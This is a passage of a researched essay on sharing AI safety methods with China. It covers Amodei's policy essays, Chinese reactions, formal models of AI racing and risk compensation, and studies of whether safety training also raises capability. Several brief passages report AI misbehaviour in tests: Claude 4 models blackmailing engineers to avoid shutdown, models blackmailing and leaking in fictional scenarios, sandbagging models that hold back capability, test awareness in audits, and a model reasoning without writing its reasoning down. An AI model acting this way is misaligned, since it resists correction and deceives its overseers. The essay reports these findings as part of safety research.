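In his 2026 essays, Amodei accepts that the United States needs China's cooperation on safety, but he also wants to preserve the American lead. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment with one another and deny them to adversaries. The coalition's regulators would learn from one another how to measure and reduce the risks of AI. The essay doesn't propose giving safety methods to adversaries. Other countries could join by meeting the coalition's standards, but these include rejecting AI-powered repression, so China would have to change a great deal to qualify.

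*We Must Pace the Frontier* argues for slowing the development of more capable AI so that safety work can keep up. Amodei wants companies to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. He wants democracies to agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that those governments comply. He wrote that a worldwide slowdown would require China's cooperation, because China has by far the most advanced AI of any autocratic country.

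Until then, Amodei wants any American slowdown to be "limited by the lead" over China, as Shultz quotes him. That lead depends on how capable Chinese AI is, so the Americans couldn't slow down for longer just because Chinese systems had become safer. To preserve the lead, he would keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, tighten security at American companies, and crack down on unauthorized distillation, in which a company trains a model on the outputs of a competitor's better one.

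In the November sequel, Amodei describes his plan as pursuing coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and welcomes a new hotline between the two countries for reporting incidents. He also says Anthropic's safety work is supposed to influence the rest of the industry by giving other companies published technical innovations they can adopt. He doesn't say these have to be American companies.

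Anthropic's published safety methods also reach Chinese companies, which may conflict with its other aims. Anthropic says democracies must lead in AI and should decide "not to make it easier for the CCP to catch up". Publishing the methods is consistent with that position if they make Chinese AI safer without making it much more capable.

### The Chinese response

The Chinese government answered Amodei's September essay within two days, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt efforts to govern it. *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said it was full of provisions for containing China.

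Neither reply rejected cooperation on safety. The head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for the country to speed up work on a system for preventing and managing AI security risks. But Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, told the Associated Press that an obvious question for Beijing was what the cooperation would consist of if the United States wanted China's help with safety while restricting its access to advanced computing. One possible answer is safety methods, which the United States could share without selling China any chips.

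Chinese engineers would have to be willing to use the methods, and some have come to distrust the companies that would supply them. Irene Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026) describes a widely read blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He wants everyone to have cheap access to the best AI, which he says is why he works at a company that releases its models openly. If Liu applied the decision model from China's side, with Anthropic as the rival, he would set *r* very low.

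Zhang calls the comparison with Hitler abhorrent, but reports that Chinese technologists' comments on the post were overwhelmingly supportive and that some accused Anthropic of "techno-fascism". Commenters on a viral post aren't a representative sample, but Zhang thinks the group in China with the closest contact with American AI researchers is starting to see them as motivated only by hostility to China. Engineers who believe that may dismiss an American safety warning as a trick to slow them down.

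A large American lead could also be dangerous in itself. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics, a research group, warned that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or try to disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became lasting. The decision model leaves out this risk of war, and including it would reduce the value of staying ahead.

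### Would American control be any better?

The model gives a controlled American AI a value of 1, but some people dispute that it would be better than a Chinese one. Tomás B. (2025) raised the question on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as humans, and USG is the United States government.

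In one of the most popular replies, Erich Grunewald argued that the world would be less likely to hear about reckless decisions or early warning signs in China, because the state controls the media. He added that American voters, courts, journalists and non-profits have more power to restrain a government or company that misuses AI. Another commenter, ProgramCrafter, replied that the top laboratories publish little wherever they are and that the two countries are equally opaque. OpenAI's incident with Hugging Face became public in 2026, which supports Grunewald, although nobody knows how many incidents laboratories in either country have kept quiet.

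Jackson Wagner added that China has a much smaller community of people working on AI safety, and that more of its research probably deals with problems such as factual errors and politically incorrect answers. Mitchell_Porter responded with a 2024 report in which Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of advanced AI and identified 11 key research groups. If Wagner is right, that is a reason both to expect a Chinese lead to be dangerous and to share safety research, since outsiders can help with a shortage of safety knowledge.

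Other replies to Tomás B. compared what the two governments would do with an AI they controlled. The commenter sammyboiz expected the CCP to distribute the wealth from AI more equally, given how American inequality has grown. Wagner gave Xi Jinping, China's leader, some credit for reducing poverty but pointed to the repression of Hong Kong, Tibet and above all Xinjiang, which Wagner thought was worse than anything the United States had done to its own citizens.

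A commenter called sanyer questioned whether democracy would make much difference, arguing that whichever group controlled an AI far more capable than humans would have an overwhelming advantage over everyone else in its own country and could ignore the courts and the voters. Mateusz Bagiński suggested that such an AI might find a better way of combining people's preferences, and so give them more influence than they have now. Sanyer agreed this was possible but thought the AI would more likely serve its creators or whoever controlled it.

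Amodei doesn't take American restraint for granted either. He wants to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, and to have courts and legislatures, as well as commanders, oversee such weapons. He seems to think it is better for democracies to hold powerful AI only if they strengthen their own safeguards first.

Shultz accepts that China uses AI for censorship and surveillance, but says the United States is the only country now relying on AI for military dominance. Shultz also disputes Amodei's claim that American companies are "carefully preventing" alignment risks. Amodei admits that incidents similar to OpenAI's, though less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. These incidents are a reason not to set the American developer's risk in the model too low, though they don't show that Chinese companies are equally careful.

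In the discussion that Tomás B. started, a commenter called Afterimage, who is neither American nor Chinese, expected both governments to take over their countries' AI projects as the systems became powerful. Afterimage gave America a slight edge but could see little good coming from either Donald Trump or Xi in that position. Someone who thinks the two governments are about equally bad, but either is better than an AI nobody controls, should set *r* close to 1. Sharing then raises the expected value in both versions of the model. With *r* at exactly 1, the increase is from 0.88 to 0.90 if only the leader's failure matters, and from 0.72 to 0.81 if either failure would ruin everyone.

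## Formal models of racing: could better safety tools make a rival less careful?

In the decision model, American safety methods halve a Chinese developer's risk of losing control. In practice, that would happen only if the developer kept working as before. With better protection, it might build more powerful systems or release them after less testing. This response, called risk compensation, can cancel some or all of the safety gain.

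### Car drivers and racing drivers

In the mid to late 1960s, the American government made carmakers fit seat belts, padded instrument panels and steering columns that absorb the force of a crash, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had responded by taking more risks. Peltzman recalled in *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* that his research assistant had compared the actual number of deaths with an estimate of how many people would have died without the rules, and found no benefit. According to Peltzman, the rules saved people inside cars, but more people outside them died.

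Other researchers disputed the size of the effect. Robertson's *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977) pointed to several studies in which seat belts and federal standards had substantially reduced deaths among people in cars. Crandall and Graham's *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (1984) found some risk compensation, but the direct effect of the safety devices seemed to "swamp" it. Garbacz's *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no sign of compensation. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) report that most tests have found some compensation, though usually using aggregate data, which can't be used to track individual drivers. Ordinary drivers probably offset part of the safety gain, but not all of it, by driving less carefully.

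Formula One drivers may have offset the entire benefit of safety improvements by taking more risks. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* finds that safety changes in the sport between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Racing drivers have more to gain from speeding than ordinary drivers do, because it may win them a race rather than get them home a few minutes earlier. AI developers also compete for a prize, so they may respond to better safety tools more like racing drivers.

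### A developer choosing its speed

Suppose a developer chooses a speed *v*, where more speed means more powerful systems sooner. It gains a benefit *b*(*v*) and faces a small chance of disaster, *av*, which would cost it *L*. The number *a* is the danger of each unit of speed, and a better safety tool lowers it. The developer maximizes *b*(*v*) − *aLv*, so it speeds up until the benefit of a little more speed equals the extra expected loss:

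*b*′(*v*) = *aL*

A lower *a* makes any given speed safer, but it also encourages the developer to go faster. Which effect is larger depends on how quickly the marginal benefit of speed, *b*′(*v*), falls as speed rises. The measure of this is η = −*v* · *b*″(*v*)/*b*′(*v*). A 1% increase in speed lowers *b*′(*v*) by about η%. If η is constant, *b*′(*v*) is proportional to *v*^(−η), so the chosen speed is proportional to *a*^(−1/η) and the chance of disaster, *av*, is proportional to *a*^(1−1/η). A better tool reduces the risk only if that exponent is positive, meaning η is above 1.

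Three examples show what happens when a new tool halves *a*:

| Benefit *b*(*v*) | η | Chosen speed | Chance of disaster | Speed after halving *a* | Risk after halving *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1/*v* | 2 | 1/√(*aL*) | √(*a*/*L*) | 1.41 times as high | 0.71 times as high |
| ln *v* | 1 | 1/(*aL*) | 1/*L* | twice as high | unchanged |
| √*v* | 0.5 | 1/(4*a*²*L*²) | 1/(4*aL*²) | four times as high | twice as high |

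The number *a* affects the risk a developer takes in the same way that the price of petrol affects what drivers spend on it. If the price halves and people drive 41% further, they spend less on petrol. If they drive four times as far, they spend twice as much.

A developer that can't go any faster gets the full benefit of a better tool. If a shortage of chips already keeps a Chinese company from moving as fast as it would like, halving *a* halves its risk.

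So far the developer has borne the whole loss. If it bears only a quarter and the rest falls on other people, it acts as if *L* were a quarter as large and goes faster. The chance of disaster is then twice as high when η is 2, four times as high when η is 1, and sixteen times as high when η is 0.5. Halving *a* still changes the risk by the same proportion as before, but the risk is higher to begin with.

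Whether a better tool is worth having also depends on who bears the loss. A developer that bears the whole loss always gains from the tool, even in the √*v* example, because the benefit of going four times as fast outweighs the doubled risk. But Americans would share the losses from a Chinese disaster without necessarily sharing the benefits of faster Chinese progress, so the doubled risk could simply leave them worse off.

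### Who receives the tool

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precautions *s* between 0 (none) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them.

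In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one of *n* teams cuts its precautions *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*, where *e* is the teams' enmity. The cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster if that team wins, and each team wins one time in *n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), with *s* capped at 1. If μ and *e* are both 1, two teams choose precautions of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams' enmity falls to 0.5, they take full precautions.

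When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leading team always wins and takes precautions of Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead and *e* is the enmity between teams. If it took more, the second team would find it worthwhile to skimp on precautions and overtake it. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's precautions are 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%.

Armstrong and colleagues did not model the sharing of safety tools, but their model is easy to extend so that full precautions slow the leader by *k*₁ units of speed and the laggard by *k*₂, instead of by 1 each. The laggard can then overtake with precautions of up to (*k*₁*s* − Δ)/*k*₂, and does so if that is more than (1 − *e*)*s*, the value to it of the leader's success. The leader therefore chooses *s* = Δ/(*k*₁ − *k*₂(1 − *e*)). The table shows the effect of a tool that reduces the slowdown from precautions by 20%, with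 the same lead and enmity.

| Who has the tool | Leader's precautions | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.40 | 60% |
| Laggard only | 0.33 | 67% |
| Both | 0.50 | 50% |
| Leader only | 0.67 | 33% |

If a leader that already has the tool shares it, the chance of disaster rises from 33% to 50%. The laggard can compete with less danger to itself, so the leader has to cut its precautions to stay ahead. If enmity is 1, sharing makes no difference, because the laggard gets nothing from the leader's success and will overtake whenever it can.

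This result depends on the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, so the laggard's carelessness does no harm. It also assumes that sharing doesn't change enmity, but Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals could build trust by sharing technologies or discoveries. In the extended model, sharing reduces the risk if it lowers enmity from 0.5 to below 0.375.

In a later model, a state that is behind can cause a disaster without catching up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that want a strategic advantage from a new technology. Each has one of three levels of knowledge and may advance a level by chance in each period. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state at the highest level can deploy safely. A disaster reduces both states' payoffs by 1,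 while losing the race reduces a state's payoff by *e*, which is less than 1.

A laggard gives up if it is far behind, and waits if it doesn't much mind losing. It is dangerous when it is bitterly opposed to the leader and just capable enough to win by taking risks. The leader may then take more risks too, hoping to win before the laggard causes a disaster. If such a laggard catches up, the overall risk falls, because it can get the same performance from technology it understands better. If the laggard is weaker or less hostile, catching up raises the risk.

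China is only months behind the United States, and relations between them are tense, so China could be a laggard that would become safer by catching up. That would count against Bostrom's view that a close race is more dangerous. But Stafford and colleagues warn against generalizing too far, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better than trying to change the gap.

### Small improvements and large ones

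Stafford and colleagues also examined what happens when both states' most powerful technology becomes safer. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If each attempt to deploy the most powerful version carries more than about a 20% chance of disaster, neither state deploys anything while the gap lasts. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard still waits, but both states will deploy the most powerful version if the laggard catches up. Below about 17%, both always deploy it.

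An improvement from 21% to 16% can therefore make the race more dangerous, because two cautious states become reckless. Once the danger is below 17%, both are already reckless, so every further improvement helps. When enmity is higher, states become reckless at higher levels of danger, so a safety improvement is more likely to help. It may therefore be better to share safety research with a bitter enemy than with a moderate rival.

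Stafford and colleagues give autonomous weapons as an example. Major powers had held back from fielding fully autonomous robotic weapons for fear of terrible mistakes, and a partial advance in safety might persuade them to go ahead while the weapons were still dangerous. Stafford and colleagues advise researchers that it may sometimes be better to share safety work on powerful weapons only once it reduces the risk substantially. Another option is to make a less powerful technology safer, so that states choose it instead.

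In the model, both states' technology becomes safer together. If only the laggard's technology became safer, the same reasoning suggests that the laggard would gamble sooner and that the leader might hurry to deploy first. If only the leader's became safer, the leader might deploy earlier, which would be safer only if it ended the race before the laggard gambled.

Trager, Bova and colleagues studied the same problem for companies in their safety-performance tradeoff model, which Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains. Each company chooses how much safety to give up for performance. Researchers then share an alignment breakthrough with every company. The companies can use it to make the same systems safer or to build more powerful systems at the old level of risk, and competition can push them so far towards more powerful systems that the whole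 safety gain disappears. The risk ends up higher than before only if the breakthrough helps at every level of performance and a particular formula determines the winner. Modeling Cooperation thinks this is highly unlikely in practice.

The safety gain remains if companies are already near the limit of the performance they can afford. A company that cares little about safety will already be there, so it can't use a breakthrough to raise performance much further. If only a laggard had the breakthrough, it could offer better performance at the same risk and put more pressure on the leader, much as in the extended version of Armstrong and colleagues' model. If only the leader had it, some of that pressure would ease.

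### What rivals learn about each other

Sharing safety research can also reveal how advanced each side is. Armstrong and colleagues found that this knowledge could be dangerous. With two teams, and with μ and *e* both set to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows either team's capability. It is 67% if each team knows only its own capability or if both teams know both.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, found a more mixed result. In their model, states divide their effort between performance and safety, and the more decisive the race, the more a small lead in performance raises a state's chance of winning. States compete less if they discover that their capabilities are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they discover that they are close. Overall, the race is less risky when capabilities are public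 than when each state knows only its own, unless the race is highly decisive. A state may also put too much effort into performance because it overestimates its rival.

A safety paper that also reveals how advanced its developer's AI models are could calm a Chinese competitor or alarm it. The formal model has no separate variable for a better safety tool. A tool for the laggard would presumably help if the laggard used the benefit to improve safety, but do harm if the tool brought the two sides close together in a highly decisive race. A tool for the leader alone would tend to widen the gap, and both sides might compete less.

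### Recent estimates

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantified risk compensation using a model of three identical companies. The companies race through the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each decides how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable, and a catastrophe would ruin all three. At the start, each spends 50% on capabilities, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%, a figure Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

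Gan then made safety research in the model 25% more productive. If the companies kept to the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63%. But they raise the share of computing power spent on capabilities to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. For productivity improvements of 25% to 100%, the faster race cancels 26% to 34% of the gain in safety, leaving most of it intact.

The percentages depend on untested assumptions. The model also gives all three companies the better methods in every case and leaves out foreign rivals. Even so, a figure of about 30% gives an idea of how much risk compensation could matter in the earlier decision model. In that model, sharing cut the Chinese developer's risk from 20% to 10%. With 30% of the gain cancelled, the risk would fall only to 13%. If only the leader's failure matters, sharing would then be worthwhile when *r*, the value of a controlled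 Chinese AI, is above 0.78, up from 0.69. If either failure ruins everyone, the threshold for *r* rises from −0.54 to −0.22. If risk compensation were complete, sharing would be worthwhile only for someone who preferred a controlled Chinese AI to an American one.

Two other models from 2026 show why the type of safety research matters. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two companies develop a technology that becomes more dangerous as it advances. They stop once the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes, reaches the proportional gain in profit from a little more progress. If that gain is always *m* and the hazard at technology level *x* is *kx*, the companies stop at *x* = *m*/*k*, after running a total hazard of *m*²/(2*k*). A tool that halves *k* lets them go twice as far and doubles the total hazard, so a 10% chance of disaster becomes 19%. As in the √*v* example, the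 value of further progress does not fall quickly enough to prevent this.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead assume that AI is safe while its capabilities stay below a threshold, which safety research raises at a steady rate. The companies can race past the threshold or keep pace with it. Let *g* be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the companies' top speed. In the simplest case, the hazard above the threshold is a constant, λ. A company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The companies can sustain a safe pace if λ is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β), and a permanent race is stable if λ is no more than (1 − *g*)α.

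With α at 2, β at 1 and *g* at 0.5, these cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If λ is 0.9, the companies might either race or keep to a safe pace. Suppose safety research speeds up, so that it keeps up better with capabilities and *g* rises to 0.6. The cutoffs fall to 0.4 and 0.8, which encourages restraint because a permanent race is no longer stable. If researchers instead make it less dangerous to exceed the threshold, so that λ falls to 0.4 while *g* stays at 0.5, their work encourages racing because the companies can no longer sustain a safe pace.

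The threshold is the same for both companies, so the model can't be used to compare giving safety tools to the company that is behind with giving them to the leader. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. They add that restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide their most advanced systems, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. That is a reason to reveal capabilities, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found reasons to conceal them. The findings differ because Fudenberg and Koh's companies can see and react to what a rival has done, while Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose their precautions only once.

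Limits on speed would prevent most risk compensation. In Gan's model, making every company spend 25% of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, reduced the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. Adding a common limit on capability research reduced it to 4%. Limits are harder to agree on between countries than within one. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds that, in a model of two countries, a pause on capabilities can benefit both while safety research continues, but it lasts only as long as each has time to respond if the other secretly cheats. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) suggests a bargain in which the leader shares technical discoveries and the laggard gives up one kind of technology. When the rewards for being ahead are high, this works only if the gap between the two is neither too wide nor too narrow.

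### Do people and companies behave this way?

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested some of these ideas on people. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reproduces the game, a safe choice moved a player forward by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5, and the race lasted nine rounds on average. Unsafe choices raised the player's chance of losing everything, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version.

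The maximum risk affected what players chose, but so did their early choices, their opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind. That fear fits Stafford and colleagues' account of the frustrated laggard. It also suggests that a developer's response to a safety tool depends on more than the danger the tool removes. But a player's unsafe choices endangered only that player, whereas an AI disaster could harm both sides.

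Company leaders describe a situation much like the one in the models. Fudenberg and Koh report that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei both said they would favour slowing down if all their competitors did. That September, six American AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but, as Gan notes, sets no limit on speed. The leaders' statements are weak evidence, since a company may find it convenient to blame its rivals for its own haste.

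The trade-off between safety and speed may be smaller than the models suggest. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety laws then under discussion would add about 1% to the cost of training a model, and the next round of proposals perhaps another 1%. If precautions are that cheap, a company gains very little by skimping on them, and the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model would take full precautions. But the estimate covers requirements such as testing, disclosure and outside audits. Delaying a release for months costs more because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, a less cautious competitor may take the customers.

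Real developers also don't weigh every risk the way the models assume. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* notes that a developer may not choose safety measures by weighing the safety they add against what it gives up to use them. It might adopt a measure because a law requires it or customers expect it. In that case, a better tool might not make the developer any faster. The models also treat each state or company as a single decision-maker, and most assume that safety tools don't make AI more capable.

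Chinese developers' behaviour gives some reason to expect only modest risk compensation. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking and biology tasks, so the company had few precautions left to relax against that kind of misuse. Zhipu resembles the careless companies in the safety-performance tradeoff model, for which almost any improvement helps. Its shortage of chips also limits how much it can speed up. But better control might persuade the Chinese army to use AI in weapons that it now considers too unreliable.

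Nobody appears to have measured whether a developer sped up because it acquired a better safety method. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a possible example, since companies might not have dared to release such capable chatbots without it. But RLHF also made the chatbots much more useful, so companies would have had good reason to release them faster even without considering the risk.

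## Experiments on whether safety methods also make AI more capable

Experiments have shown that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes an AI system's abilities, although most of the racing models assume that a better safety tool leaves them unchanged.

### How human feedback made GPT-3 more useful

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had learned to predict the next piece of text on web pages. Given a request, it continued the text in whatever way seemed likely, so it might add more requests instead of answering. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to make GPT-3 do what users wanted. They hired 40 contractors to write good answers to a range of requests, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Next, as is usual in RLHF, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers to each request, a reward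 model learned from the rankings to score answers, and an algorithm adjusted GPT-3 to raise its scores.

The side effect on capability comes from how contractors rank the model's answers. They mark down answers that are insulting, but also those that are wrong, incomplete or off topic. The reward model combines these judgments into one score, so training the language model to raise that score makes it more competent as well as better behaved.

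The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. When both had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. InstructGPT also made things up about half as often as GPT-3 in tasks such as summarizing a document. Other safety gains were smaller. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when both were asked to be respectful, and it was no less biased.

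RLHF lowered GPT-3's scores on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, a loss known as an "alignment tax". Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced the loss by mixing ordinary training text into the final stage of training. The resulting model, InstructGPT, could also follow instructions about computer code, and sometimes instructions in other languages, although its fine-tuning data included very few examples of either. This suggests that RLHF mostly brought out abilities GPT-3 already had. A company or an army would still count that as a gain, because it makes those abilities easier to use.

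OpenAI used similar training for ChatGPT later in 2022, and RLHF became a standard part of building chatbots. According to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's safety training for the Claude 4 models of 2025 still consisted mostly of RLHF data from ordinary chats. This training didn't prepare the models to work as agents, and in fictional test scenarios they sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Laboratories have since expanded their use of another kind of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the outcome of its work.

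Nobody could withhold RLHF from a rival now, because OpenAI published the recipe.

### Which safety tests track capability

Researchers usually judge safety methods by benchmarks, or standard tests. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether models do better on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable. To measure capability, they took the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and standardized the results on each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the results that varies most from model to model, and took this sum as each model's capability score. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the results. A large model from the French company Mistral scored 4.85, and a very small one from Alibaba scored −7.56.

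Ren and colleagues then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on capability and their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. Higher safety scores always mean safer behaviour, so a negative correlation means more capable models tend to be less safe.

| Benchmark | What a safe model does | Correlation with capability |
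|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts correctly | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognizes right and wrong in everyday situations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives helpful answers in conversation | 79% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 29% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Refuses harmful requests despite tricks written by people | −31% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in adventure games | −50% |
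| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the top four tests in the table measure little besides capability. The same was true of about half of the safety benchmarks Ren and colleagues examined. A company could score well on these benchmarks by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety.

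The choice of formula can also make a big difference. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy because it partly measures accuracy itself. Another measure, which excludes accuracy, had a correlation of only 20%.

A high correlation doesn't show that a safety method makes a model more capable. Taller children tend to read better because they are older, but teaching a child to read doesn't make the child taller. Ren and colleagues compared different models. To measure a method's effect on capability, researchers have to compare the same model before and after applying it, as Ouyang and colleagues did.

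The correlations are more useful for identifying where a rival needs help. Chinese models will probably get better at avoiding misconceptions as they become more capable, whether or not Americans share research. But greater capability seems to make sycophancy worse and gives models more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, so developers have to address those problems separately. Ren and colleagues likewise advise safety researchers to work on problems that will remain as models grow.

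They also found it hard to predict which benchmarks would track capability. That is a reason to be cautious about classifications of safety research that rest on judgement alone, including Bucknall and colleagues' ratings of research areas.

Ren and colleagues' measures of alignment are open to dispute. One of them, MT-Bench, consists of 80 conversational questions, and a researcher worried about AI deceiving its developers might say it has little to do with alignment. Another is Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. *PropensityBench* (2025) instead uses Chatbot Arena ratings to measure general capability, and reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between those ratings and how safely models behaved in areas such as cybersecurity.

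### What later studies found

The largest follow-up, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. It confirmed one of Ren and colleagues' warnings. One version of BBQ, a test of social bias, ranks models more like a reasoning test than like other bias tests. It is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for a new model.

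Desai and colleagues also found that tests of different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, agree about as closely as tests of the same capability, which supports Ren and colleagues' use of a single capability score. But benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same safety property often ranked the models differently. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Ren and colleagues' data, where the three jailbreak tests agree with one another, but many of the other benchmarks that don't track capability have very little in common. The result of Sheehan's rough test, which compares a technique's gains in safety and capability, could therefore depend on which safety benchmark researchers use.

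Small samples are another problem. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied safety tests for AI agents, including one in which a model reads records of agents' work and decides which are unsafe. A model's success at recognizing harmless records had a correlation of 0.85 with its general knowledge among the first nine models, but only 0.16 among 20. Ren and colleagues tested 26 chat models, so their moderate correlations are less certain than their very high ones. Wang and colleagues also found that more capable models did worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44), which supports one of Ren and colleagues' more worrying results.

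### Side effects of different kinds of safety work

RLHF and other training on people's preferences have the best-documented capability gains, but *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes research in which RLHF made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. So RLHF can make a model more useful to customers while lowering its scores on tests of particular skills.

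Safeguards against misuse often make a model less capable. According to *Safety Tax* (2025), training a model to reason made it less safe, and safety training afterwards made it safe again but worse at reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training, and proposes a method to avoid it. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists other attempts to reduce the tax, such as freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning.

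However, whether a shared method makes a rival's model more capable depends on the safety training the rival already uses. Suppose its current training lowers its model's score on a reasoning test by 5 points, and the shared method would lower it by only 1. Switching would raise the model's score by 4 points, even though the shared method doesn't raise any model above its score before safety training. If the rival did no safety training before, adopting the method would lower its model's score by 1 point.

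A filter that blocks dangerous requests before they reach a model doesn't change the model's abilities. But Bucknall and colleagues note that safety advances can make a system more suitable for deployment. A bank or an army, for example, might buy a filtered model that it would otherwise have rejected.

Tests for dangerous capabilities don't usually change a model either, but testers sometimes train the model to make sure that it isn't hiding what it can do. According to a December 2025 entry in *All Publications*, a list from the research group FAR.AI, such training restores the full performance of models that were holding back, but can also improve models that weren't. Sharing the test questions and results therefore carries less risk of increasing capabilities than sharing the training method, though the questions might still reveal dangerous information.

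Ren and colleagues left out interpretability, the inspection of a model's inner workings, because it had no well-established benchmarks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes its use in Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Tests unexpectedly found no misaligned behaviour, so researchers altered the model's internal activity to make it less aware that it was being tested. Because they made this change only during testing, it didn't improve the product that customers use. But a better understanding of how models work could also help developers build stronger ones, as Blomquist and colleagues warned.

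Interpretability may become more important for safety as models improve. Developers often look for misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. A Chinese developer whose models changed in the same way would need methods for looking inside them.

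### Do the methods work on another developer's models?

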